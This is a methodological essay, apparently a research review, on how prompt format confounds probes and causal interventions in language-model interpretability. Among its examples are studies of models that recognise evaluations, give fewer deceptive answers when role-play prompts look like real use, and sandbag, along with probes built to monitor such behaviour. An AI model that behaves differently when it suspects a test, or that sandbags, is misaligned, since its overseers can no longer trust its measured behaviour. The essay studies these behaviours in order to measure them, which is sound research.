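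The MuTual lines make this explanation more likely. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, as a stand-in for a conversational test. An opening line contains no question to answer and hardly anything that could reveal a test, yet the second probe classified every one as a test at layer 24. It was probably detecting the difference between people talking to each other and people giving instructions to an assistant. Length may also have contributed to the result. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the original benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages, so the test prompts tend to be shorter within each format.

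Devbunova also tried the probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test models' safeguards. Both probes classified every prompt as real use. The prompts imitate user requests, so perhaps nothing in them marks them as tests. Still, the second probe has not detected a test from any source outside its training data.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the source problem in training by using 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but framed it differently. One prompt in each pair began "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The difference between the average hidden states for the two framings gave them a probe direction. At its best layer, the probe separated tests from real use with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models, but at several layers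 of the Olmo models the AUC was below chance. The source problem returned in the test data, because the real-use prompts all came from one collection of user conversations and the test prompts came from a benchmark on honesty.

They then steered four of the models along this direction. Pushing towards the "evaluator" side made responses mention being tested more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is better evidence than the AUC that the direction is related to tests. But without steering, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, and in most of the models a random direction predicted it about as well.

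### Format as evidence of a test

So far, format has looked like a nuisance that fools probes. It is also a good clue. Suppose one prompt in ten is a test, and that lettered options appear in 80% of tests but in only 2% of real messages. A model that sees lettered options should then put the chance of a test at

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 82%

Devbunova counts the 94.5% as false positives because the messages came from users. But the model has no access to a message's origin, and a rewritten message looks just like a test. If the model suspected a test because of the format, as a person might recognise an exam by its layout, a perfect probe for that suspicion would also score near 94.5%. Format would then be a mediator between a prompt's origin and the model's suspicion, and subtracting it would be overadjustment.

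Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were tests or real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details, such as invented website names. In models of about 12 billion parameters, the share fell to roughly 60%, and about 35% of reasons involved recognising a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but an intervention supports them. When another language model rewrote 200 prompts to remove wording associated with tests, the six models changed their answer from "test" to "real use" 48% of the time on average.

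*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a suspicion changes what models do. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each of 371 role-playing scenarios, and kept the version that the 2025 probe rated most like real use. They then gave the originals and the rewrites to six models. With the rewrites, deceptive answers were less common by an average of about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals were each about 13 points more common. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 205 deceptive answers to the originals and 97 to the rewrites. The answers of the smallest model, GPT OSS 20B, barely changed.

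Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluation awareness, but their rewrites also changed the task. One original tells the model to play an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, then has the manager ask what went wrong. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager. A model that lies in the first version is playing its assigned part, while in the second it is advising a real person. It could easily be more honest in the second version without considering whether it was being tested. As a control, they altered sentences at random, but they report only that the probe's scores stayed about the same, not how the models behaved. The probe also still rated nearly three quarters of the chosen rewrites as test-like.

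The experiment shows that presentation can have a large effect on honesty. Explaining that effect requires keeping format in the analysis, even if the cause turns out to have nothing to do with tests.

### Correcting scores for code

Studies of evaluation awareness have no independent record of whether the model suspects a test, whereas running a program shows whether its code works. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, therefore used code to check residualization against a known answer. They adjusted the scores that models give to texts instead of adjusting hidden states, so their results concern whether a corrected measurement is better and don't show how a model works inside. The arithmetic is the same as for hidden states, but with a single score in place of thousands of numbers.

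Weon and Kang studied a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. For each of 353 programming problems, they prepared a correct solution, a version with one small bug, and a commented copy of each. They ran every version to confirm that the comments didn't change what the code does. They then residualized the reward model's scores on nine format features, such as the number of lines and the density of comments.

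| Difference in score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct instead of buggy, no comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct instead of buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The effect of comments fell by about 0.12 for both kinds of code, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reward for correctness changed by no more than 0.003. On one problem, computing the cubes of a list of numbers, the reward model had scored a commented program that computed fourth powers higher than a plain one that computed cubes. After the adjustment, the correct program scored higher. Across all the problems, plain correct code scored higher than commented buggy code in 58.6% of cases, up from 50.7%.

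Weon and Kang guaranteed most of this success by balancing the data beforehand. In 341 of the 353 problems, the correct and buggy versions had identical format features, so residualization subtracted exactly the same amount from both and couldn't change the difference between them. The protection came from the balanced data, because residualization has no mechanism for preserving information about correctness.

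The correction also depended on a good description of format. Controlling only for length, a common practice, raised the effect of comments on correct code from 0.083 to 0.620. The reward model gave higher scores for the descriptive block of text at the start of a commented program but lower scores for a single bare comment line. A linear correction for length treated both as added text, and more flexible length corrections also failed.

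Even the nine features were not enough when the style of the comments changed. Weon and Kang wrote comments in three new styles and applied the original correction without refitting it:

| Comments added to correct code | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, similar layout | −0.159 | +0.195 |
| A comment at the end of each line | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| A description at the top and blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 |

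The correction worked fairly well for one style, overshot for another and made the third twice as bad. Fitting it on both the original style and the first new one made the results for the other two worse. This happened because the first new style has almost the same length and number of lines and comments as the original, but the reward model penalised it instead of rewarding it, so no formula based on those features could correct both. Residualizing hidden states on "format" has the same limit, since the result holds for the formats in the data and may not extend to others.

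### Better on a slice, worse overall

Most data doesn't balance format against quality. Weon and Kang studied such data using SQuAD, a collection of questions and passages, and a model that scores how relevant a sentence is to a question. The score should be higher for the sentence that contains the answer. Their surface features included the sentence's length, its words and how many of those words also appear in the question. They fixed every step of the analysis before computing any relevance scores.

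They first trained a classifier to find the answer sentences from surface features alone, and called the sentences it got wrong the *slice*. After residualization, the AUC of the relevance scores rose from 0.706 to 0.882 on the slice but fell from 0.932 to 0.836 on the full dataset. The adjusted scores also ranked each question's sentences less accurately, at least for questions with a sentence in the slice. In every other natural dataset where the slice AUC rose, the full-dataset AUC also fell.

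The gain on the slice may not be a correction, because the way Weon and Kang chose the slice favours residualization. The slice contains irrelevant sentences that look relevant, for instance because they repeat words from the question, and relevant sentences that look irrelevant. Residualization lowers the scores of the irrelevant sentences, while the relevant ones lose little or even gain. Weon and Kang demonstrate the problem with a simulated score that depends on quality and not on format, in data where quality and format have a correlation of 0.8. Although this score had no format effect to correct, residualization raised the AUC on the slice from 0.903 to 0.987 while lowering the overall AUC from 0.973 to 0.748.

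The gain on SQuAD fell from 0.176 to 0.155 when Weon and Kang checked the scores against answers marked by different people, so errors in the labels don't fully explain it. But the gain has little practical use, because the slice contains the cases where surface features contradict the right answer, and identifying them requires knowing the right answer.

How to interpret the overall loss depends on whether repeating the question's words is a surface feature or a sign of relevance. Weon and Kang replaced the repeated words with synonyms in 503 answer sentences, leaving the answers intact. The original score fell by 5.02 on average and the adjusted score by only 0.66, so the model does respond to shared words. The edits also made the sentences much less fluent, which may account for part of the drop. The experiment doesn't show that the model is wrong to use shared words, since a sentence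 that shares words with a question is more likely to answer it. Similarly, in work on evaluation awareness, lettered options are both a surface feature and a sign that the prompt is a test.

### A procedure that can refuse

Weon and Kang turn these results into a procedure for reporting adjusted scores:

1. If pairs of texts differ in format and have the same quality, compare the effect of format before and after the adjustment, and report that.
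2. Otherwise, try to predict the correct labels from surface features alone. Stop if the AUC is below 0.65 or if the prediction errors don't include examples of both labels.
3. Check whether surface features predict at least 5% of the variance in the scores, and whether the scores' AUC is at least 0.03 lower on the slice than overall. Refuse to adjust if either condition fails.
4. Subtract the predicted part. If the result still has a correlation above 0.05 with the surface prediction, don't claim to have removed the surface signal.
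5. Report a gain on the slice only if its confidence interval lies above zero, and always report the change on the full dataset beside it.

The adjusted score never replaces the original one. Weon and Kang describe the thresholds as rules of thumb, and the procedure often stops without making an adjustment, as it did in six of the twelve cases in their main analysis. It also left relevance scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 on another question-answering dataset unadjusted, because surface features predicted only 3% of their variance, compared with 31% for an older model. When Weon and Kang later ran the full analysis on seven datasets that had failed the second step, three showed a gain, so the procedure is sometimes too strict.

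The procedure would stop at the second step in the Qwen3-14B experiment, because dataset source and reasoning type coincide there and the slice would be empty.

### Removing the text that gives a behaviour away

Some researchers control for surface features by removing text instead of subtracting a prediction. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined probes meant to detect sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The prompt or the model's written reasoning often reveals the behaviour openly, for example in an instruction to answer badly. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting.

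The study treats this text as leakage, which is reasonable for a monitor, because a monitor should catch a model that is hiding its behaviour, and a probe that only detects an instruction to sandbag adds nothing to reading the instruction. The study tested this directly on models trained to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. The AUC for bias was 0.58 in these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging it was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89.

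The answer changes if the question is how the behaviour comes about. When a model sandbags because of an instruction, the instruction is the cause, and written reasoning such as "I should get this one wrong" may be a step towards the wrong answer. A weaker signal after removing both doesn't show that the probe had detected something irrelevant. Tests on the specially trained models can't show this either, because training may produce sandbagging through a different mechanism than an instruction does. A probe for the instructed mechanism could miss the trained one even if it had never relied on wording.

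The result also depends on whether a researcher hides the text from the probe or from the model. If the instruction stays in the prompt and the probe is given only the hidden states of later tokens, a surviving signal shows that those states carry information about the instruction. Deleting the instruction from the prompt may remove the behaviour itself, leaving nothing to detect.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered their AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes relied on surface cues. But an AUC that far below chance means that the probes nearly always ranked harmless requests as more malicious than harmful ones, so the edited prompts still differed systematically. Deleting words can also remove the intent, since a request to steal a password is no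 longer clearly malicious without the word "steal". The paper's other test is more informative because it compares malicious and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary.

### Reaction time in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute about reaction time. In many experiments, participants switch between rules, such as pressing the left button for a circle under one rule and the right button under another. Researchers try to decode the current rule from patterns of activity in a brain scan. People may respond more slowly under one rule than the other, and brain activity also varies with the time spent on a task.

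Experimenters usually balance the rules so that neither is harder on average. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, pointed out that this doesn't protect a decoding study from differences in difficulty within each participant. Suppose half the participants are 50 milliseconds slower under rule A and the other half are 50 milliseconds slower under rule B. The average difference in reaction time is zero, and so is the average difference in any brain signal that only tracks reaction time. But a classifier trained separately on each participant can use that signal to identify the rule. Its accuracy doesn't depend on which rule was slower, so the effect doesn't cancel when accuracies are averaged across participants.

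In their own scans, Todd and colleagues could decode the rule from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, but they no longer could after regressing out reaction time. They asked whether earlier reports of rule representations might instead reflect reaction time or difficulty.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They compared two ways of removing reaction time in their own dataset and found that neither made much difference to how well they could decode the rule. They agreed that decoding is highly sensitive to confounds and that researchers must think carefully about what differs between their conditions, but did not see this as a reason to return to less sensitive methods.

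In the dataset where decoding survives the adjustment, the rule signal doesn't depend on reaction time, so researchers don't have to decide whether reaction time is a confounder or an effect of the rule. In the dataset where decoding disappears, the conclusion depends on that decision. Reaction time comes after much of the brain activity that the scan records, and a rule may slow someone down because of the way their brain carries it out. Regressing out reaction time would then remove part of the rule's own effect. That makes sense when testing whether a region encodes a rule's content apart from its difficulty, but it is overadjustment when testing whether the region works differently under the two rules. Subtracting response length from Qwen3-14B's hidden states raises the same problem.

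Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) explain in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses* that a stronger signal in a scan can mean either more intense or longer-lasting activity. Differences in response time make these hard to tell apart, but psychologists often want to explain those same differences. Mumford and colleagues recommend including response times in the statistical model of the scan, which makes the assumption explicit but leaves the researcher to interpret it.

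### What separates the good cases from the bad

Whether controlling for format corrects or damages a finding depends largely on how much format overlaps with what is being studied, and Weon and Kang measured the effect of this overlap directly. They returned to their 353 programming problems and kept one correct and one buggy solution for each. For some problems they kept the commented correct solution and the plain buggy one, and for the rest they kept the plain correct solution and the commented buggy one. By varying the proportions, they changed how well comments predicted correctness without changing any solution or its score. The scores now came from language models asked to rate each solution's correctness from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

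| Problems whose correct solution has the comments | Correlation of comments with correctness | Pairs ranked correctly, before | Pairs ranked correctly, after | AUC gain on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | 82.7% | 84.7% | +0.031 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 83.3% | 72.5% | +0.080 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 82.2% | 56.9% | +0.128 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 82.0% | 50.1% | No slice |

Residualization was harmless when comments were unrelated to correctness, but it reduced the judge's accuracy to chance when comments and correctness always went together. The judge's accuracy before residualization barely changed, so the subtraction caused the drop. Meanwhile, the gain on the slice grew, so looking at that figure alone would have suggested that the correction was working better.

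The results for Claude Opus 5 were even more misleading. It ranked about 98% of the pairs correctly throughout, and in the balanced data, format features predicted none of the variance in its scores. With complete overlap, they predicted 71% only because good code now had comments and the judge recognised good code, though this could be mistaken for a heavy dependence on format. Subtracting the part of the scores that format predicted cut the share of correctly ranked pairs to 70.5%.

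Weon and Kang's procedure would have ruled out adjusting any of these scores. But in a simulation where the score did depend partly on format, some equally harmful adjustments passed every check made before subtraction. With a correlation of 0.8 between quality and format, residualization lowered the overall AUC by 0.19 and raised it on the slice by 0.58. The safe limit on overlap also varied between scores, because a badly contaminated score has more to gain from a crude correction. For a score that depended strongly on format, the correction helped until the correlation reached about 0.49, while for one that depended on it a third as much, it began to do harm at about 0.28.

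Low overlap alone doesn't justify removing format, because format may be part of what the researcher is studying. Comments can't affect whether code passes its tests, as Weon and Kang confirmed by running the code, but lettered options do affect how likely a prompt is to be a test. Devbunova's four sets of prompts separate format from origin about as well as the programming problems separate comments from correctness. Subtracting format from the hidden states for these prompts wouldn't harm a probe for a prompt's origin, but it would remove any suspicion of being tested that the model had formed from the layout. Balancing the data doesn't determine whether the researcher should study the prompt's origin or the model's suspicion.

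The cases also differ in what researchers conclude when a signal disappears. Todd and colleagues used the loss of their decoding result to question an interpretation, which did not require knowing exactly what role reaction time played. Sahoo and colleagues went further and took a similar loss as evidence that Qwen3-14B reasons uniformly. Devbunova's 94.5% figure is a good reason not to cite standard probes as evidence that models recognise tests, but Devbunova does not claim that models fail to recognise them.

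## How can a researcher find out which case applies?

When format and reasoning type coincide, no analysis of the existing hidden states can show whether format hides a model's reasoning or helps to produce it. A researcher has to vary format deliberately, record how the model solves each task, and sometimes change the hidden states. The researcher chooses the adjustment last, because that choice depends on the claim and on what the data can separate.

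### From the claim to the adjustment

1. Write down the claim and the exact quantity it needs. "Qwen3-14B reasons differently about abductive tasks" is too vague to test. "Adding four answer options to an open question changes the share of Qwen3-14B's responses that work by elimination" names a cause, an outcome and a comparison.
2. Draw the causal diagram, with an arrow for every effect that nobody has ruled out. If the tasks' authors chose a format to suit the reasoning type, the diagram needs an arrow from type to format.
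3. Count the prompts in every combination of label and format. For features such as length, use a few bands.
4. Choose the design, meaning which prompts to write, which behaviour to record and which hidden states to change.
5. Decide whether to adjust for anything. Balanced prompts often make adjustment unnecessary. Otherwise, the diagram shows which variables to use and the counts show whether the data can support them.

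In the Qwen3-14B study, the third step would have exposed the problem before anyone trained a probe:

| Reasoning type | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 0 | 250 |
| Inductive | 0 | 250 |
| Abductive | 250 | 0 |

Half the cells are empty, and regression can't supply the missing data. A researcher who can't write new prompts could probe for question subtypes within a single benchmark such as LogiQA, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest. This keeps the source constant and the layout nearly constant, but the conclusion applies only to the kinds of reasoning in that benchmark.

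### Writing the same tasks in every format

The best way to fill the empty cells is to rewrite the same content so that every reasoning type appears in every format. The researcher can then train a probe for reasoning type on prompts with options and test it on open prompts. If it still works, it detects something that doesn't depend on the options, although that could be wording such as "best explains". If it fails, the researcher should train a new probe on the open prompts. If the new probe works, that would mean the hidden states encode reasoning type differently in the two formats. If it fails too, that would suggest the original probe had relied on format.

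A large study has already crossed reasoning type with format, but it varied the format of the solution instead of the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models solve deductive, inductive and abductive tasks in ordinary text, in Python and in two languages for logic and constraint problems. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of the 12 combinations. The study shows that this kind of crossing is practical, but each task belongs to only one reasoning type, so the effect of reasoning type can't be separated from the effect of the task's source. Most models also did worse in the formal languages, especially on hard tasks, so changing the format changed the difficulty too.

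Rewriting prompts carries the same risk. Replacing an open question with a lettered list of options changes the layout, but it also supplies the possible answers. To separate these effects, a researcher can add a third version that names the same four candidates in an ordinary sentence. Comparing the model's results on this version with those on the lettered list isolates the effect of layout, and comparing them with those on the open question isolates the effect of the extra information.

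To correct for difficulty, a researcher can write easy and hard versions of the tasks in every format and compare versions of equal difficulty. This is safer than comparing only tasks that the model answers correctly in both formats. Both format and strategy affect correctness, so selecting tasks that way would condition on a collider.

### Labelling strategy and changing only the format

For claims about strategy, the labels have to come from the model's responses. Software should first replace option letters in the responses with the text of the options, and judges should then label the responses without seeing the prompts. A probe trained only on open prompts, which have no options, can't succeed by detecting whether a prompt has them. If the probe beats a baseline that predicts strategy from the kind of problem, the hidden state contains information about strategy that doesn't come from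 the presence or absence of options. If it doesn't beat the baseline, the model may not have settled on a strategy yet, or the probe may have had too few examples.

Even a perfect probe may have an accuracy well below 100%. The state at the end of the prompt is the same every time the model reads that prompt. If the model uses elimination in 70% of sampled responses, no probe of that state can predict the strategy correctly more than 70% of the time. The researcher should therefore sample several responses per prompt and use the probe to predict the share that use elimination.

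If a probe has to be trained on both formats, a score from Kumar and colleagues can show how much it relies on format. The score compares the accuracy of this mixed probe with that of a clean probe, trained on only one format. Both are tested on the exceptions, which here are derivations on prompts with options and eliminations on open prompts. If the mixed probe gets 45% of the exceptions right and the clean one 75%, the score is 1 − 45/75 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no sign of reliance on format.

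To test whether format affects strategy, a researcher needs to change only the format and compare the model's responses to the same task. Some responses will change for trivial reasons, so the researcher also needs a control in which the wording changes slightly but the format doesn't. If adding answer options shifts the share of responses that use elimination by much more than rewording does, format affects strategy.

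Finding no shift is harder to interpret. Suppose that, of 200 tasks, 30 switch to elimination when options appear and 30 switch away from it. The net effect is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of

±1.96 × √60 / 200 ≈ ±7.6 percentage points

This would rule out an average effect of 10 points but not one of 5. The two groups of 30 might also be different kinds of task that format affects in opposite ways.

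### Copying hidden states between formats

If format does affect strategy, a researcher can then test whether the effect passes through a particular hidden state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, showed how to run such tests by treating parts of a model as mediators. When they gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" was 0.14. It rose to 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In one of their experiments on GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

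For format, the researcher runs an open question and its multiple-choice version, and swaps the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Both prompts should end in the same words, so that the two states belong to the same token. The model then writes its response as usual. Four runs are needed, shown here with invented results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Responses that use elimination |
|---|---|---|
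| Open | Its own | 20% |
| Open | Copied from the version with options | 35% |
| With options | Copied from the open version | 40% |
| With options | Its own | 70% |

Adding options has a total effect of 50 points. Copying the hidden state from the prompt with options into the open prompt adds 15 points, and copying in the other direction removes 30. So 30% or 60% of the effect seems to pass through the hidden state, depending on the direction of copying.

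Neither figure is wrong. Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect in the first direction, while the natural indirect effect defined earlier corresponds to the second. The gap is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the state depends on the rest of the prompt:

70 − 35 − 40 + 20 = 15 points

In this example, the state may prepare the model to eliminate candidates, which is easier when the prompt lists some. The total effect of 50 points consists of 15 points through the state alone, 20 that bypass it and 15 that require both routes.

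*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this decomposition applies to patching in transformers and shows that the interaction can be large. The experiments used GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Restoring the output of one name-copying head in a corrupted run raised this difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same head in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. A researcher who ran only the second experiment could easily overlook the head.

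They also prove that the interaction is limited by how much the component and the rest of the model change between the two prompts. When prompts differed by a single word, patching in either direction ranked attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one model. Adding a list of options changes many words, so researchers should always patch between formats in both directions.

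Mediators can also interact. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed two groups of attention heads from Pythia 1B on a similar task with names. Removing one group raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing the other lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. Testing each group only separately would have suggested that the first was useless. Similarly, finding no effect from one hidden state doesn't rule out that format affects strategy through the model's internal states.

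### Testing what the copied state carries

A state copied from the multiple-choice version of a problem may carry the answer as well as a strategy. An *interchange intervention*, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a more specific hypothesis by combining parts of two problems. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use it in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* on questions about whether an item's price lies between two limits. The hypothesis is that the model checks each limit separately and answers "yes" if the price passes both.

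A model might be asked whether an item's price is between $5 and $9. The answer is "no" for a $3 item, which passes only the upper limit, and for a $12 item, which passes only the lower one. If a researcher copies the result of the lower-limit check from the $12 question into the $3 question, the model should now answer "yes". It can't have copied this answer, because neither question produces it. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

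To apply this test to format, the researcher would copy a state from a multiple-choice question about train times into an open question about keys. If the model then considers several floors and rejects all but one, the state carries something about strategy. If it starts discussing trains, the state carries content. Yang and colleagues used a similar control when they patched attention heads. They averaged activations over many prompts to remove specific answers, and found that activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not make the model name the country's capital.

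Huang and colleagues also found that features with a causal role were better than ordinary probes at predicting whether a model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. This suggests also testing whether a supposed strategy state still predicts the model's strategy in a format that was not used to find it.

### When a patched state is unnatural

These tests rely on the altered model still working in its usual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often produce hidden states that normal inputs don't. Such states can activate pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use, so an intervention can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

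Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could tell which successes had depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating the intervention.

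Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially vulnerable. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways, at least for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. On the same task, two common measures of how far the altered state was from normal ones identified the misleading successes less accurately than guessing.

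A better check is to examine the intervention's effects later in the network. Liu and Chen restricted each later unit to the range of values it has in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

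In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method that Liu and Chen had barred from using the main natural directions. The problem may therefore be uncommon in simple patching, but their check can't rule it out. A researcher studying format should start by copying complete states from real prompts, since the model has computed those states itself. The combination of one prompt's state with another prompt's text can still be unnatural.

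### Erasing format while the model runs

Researchers usually judge erasure by whether a probe can still detect format. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, also passed the altered states back to the model and measured its behaviour. They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, whose accuracy was about 94% before any removal. They used INLP to erase grammatical information from its last layer and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions.

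| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that the last layer needs this information, or something closely related to it. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy showed almost no relation to the effect of erasure.

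Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the control makes that result doubtful. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them destroys most of the model's ability to predict words. In a second control, the researchers gave the model the true grammatical relations as an extra input and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had also removed other useful information.

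Kumar and colleagues show that erasure can also damage a model that never used the erased concept. They trained classifiers on data in which an unwanted concept always had the same value, so the classifiers couldn't learn to rely on it and erasing it should not have affected them. But when they trained INLP on data in which the concept was correlated with the task, the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictory sentences eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded from this drop that the classifier used the concept. In one experiment, stopping INLP early made a classifier rely on the concept more than it had before.

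If a probe can still detect format after erasure, the erasure has failed and the behaviour is uninformative. If it can't and the model's strategy doesn't change, the strategy doesn't depend on the erased information in that state, though the model may still get it from other tokens. If the strategy instead changes more than it does after random removal, the model may use format, or the erasure may have damaged something correlated with it. Training the eraser on crossed prompts makes the second explanation less likely.

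Switching a property to another value may work better than erasing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored interventions on completeness (how fully they change the intended property) and selectivity (how little they change other properties). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. In BERT's last layer, INLP had a reliability of 0.46 when erasing information about whether a subject was singular or plural. A related method that used the same classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 0.83.

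Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because every sentence's subject has a grammatical number, so it is unclear what a state without one should look like. The probes they used for scoring were also not trained on such states, which may make erasure look worse than it is. The same difficulty applies to format, since every prompt has one and a state without it corresponds to no prompt. Replacing the state from a prompt with options with the state from an open prompt has a clear meaning.

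Their scoring probes also had to be trained on data in which the two properties were unrelated. Otherwise, a probe for one property might partly detect the other and falsely indicate damage. Crossed prompts would provide such data for format and reasoning type.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reports higher reliability with a method that changes the hidden state without a probe. The method moves the state to make one next word, such as "are", more likely and another, such as "is", less likely. This is useful for controlling a model, but because the method targets the output directly, a change in the output is weak evidence that the model normally uses the property. A reasoning strategy also seldom depends on a single next word.

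### Planting a signal with a known answer

Before interpreting a null result, a researcher should check whether the analysis could have found a strategy signal. One way is to give each prompt an artificial strategy label, add a fixed vector to the hidden states of the prompts labelled "elimination", and run the complete removal procedure. If the artificial labels are unrelated to format, the probe should still detect the signal afterwards. If it doesn't, the procedure is removing too much or the probe is too weak.

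The researcher should then plant a signal that depends partly on format. Suppose 80% of prompts with options and 20% of open prompts get the label "elimination", and the vector adds d to one number in the state for each prompt with that label. The added amount averages 0.8d with options and 0.2d without. Subtracting these averages leaves a mean of 0.32d for elimination and −0.32d for derivation, so the gap between the strategies shrinks to 64% of its original size. If all prompts with options and no open prompts get the label, the gap disappears, as in the earlier toy example of a format-following model.

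This check tests only the analysis, because the model doesn't use the planted numbers. To test the whole set of experiments, a researcher could train one copy of a model to use elimination whenever options appear and another to use it whenever the task is abductive. A sound procedure should identify the trigger in each copy. It should also find that Kumar and colleagues' classifiers don't use the concept.

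### The Qwen3-14B study, redesigned

Suppose a team writes 200 short scenarios, such as the one about the ring of keys, and turns each into a deductive, an inductive and an abductive question. The abductive question might ask for the best explanation of an open storeroom and a missing brass key. The team writes every question in two formats, open-ended and multiple-choice with four options, which gives 1,200 prompts. Each combination of type and format has 200 prompts, and all the prompts end in the same words. When the team splits the data for a probe, it keeps all versions of a scenario in the same part, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a scenario.

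The main outcome is the share of responses that use elimination, which means considering at least two candidate answers and rejecting all but one. The table shows invented results for three possible models. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts with options and the second is for open prompts.

| Reasoning type | Format is a nuisance | Format is a route | Format is both |
|---|---|---|---|
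| Deductive | 20% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 50% / 10% |
| Inductive | 30% / 30% | 70% / 20% | 60% / 20% |
| Abductive | 70% / 70% | 70% / 20% | 80% / 60% |

If format is a nuisance, it leaves traces in the hidden states but doesn't affect strategy, which depends on reasoning type. If it is a route, strategy depends on format alone. In the last column, strategy depends on both. If the model reasoned uniformly, as Sahoo and colleagues concluded, the rate would be roughly the same in all six cells.

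A format probe would probably score close to 100% in all these cases, because the presence of options is easy to detect. The cases differ in the model's behaviour, but the old design could hide this. If every deductive task had options and every abductive task were open, the model in the last column would use elimination on 50% of the deductive tasks and 60% of the abductive ones. That 10-point difference would greatly understate the effect of reasoning type, which is 30 points with options and 50 without.

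Suppose one number in the hidden state perfectly encodes the strategy the model will use. Subtracting each format's average would remove none of this number's variance in the first case, 25% in the second and 11% in the third. The variance removed in the last two cases is the part of the signal that format produces, so the team should instead report the effect of format within each reasoning type and the effect of reasoning type within each format.

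Patching would show whether the effect passes through the state at the end of the prompt. If format is a nuisance, copying that state from a prompt with options into an open deductive prompt should leave the rate of elimination at 20%. If format is a route, the rate might rise to 35%, as in the earlier example. If options change the strategy but copying this state doesn't, the effect probably passes through other tokens. To study the original contrast between αNLI and the other benchmarks, the team would also need versions with two options.

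### How many tasks does steering need?

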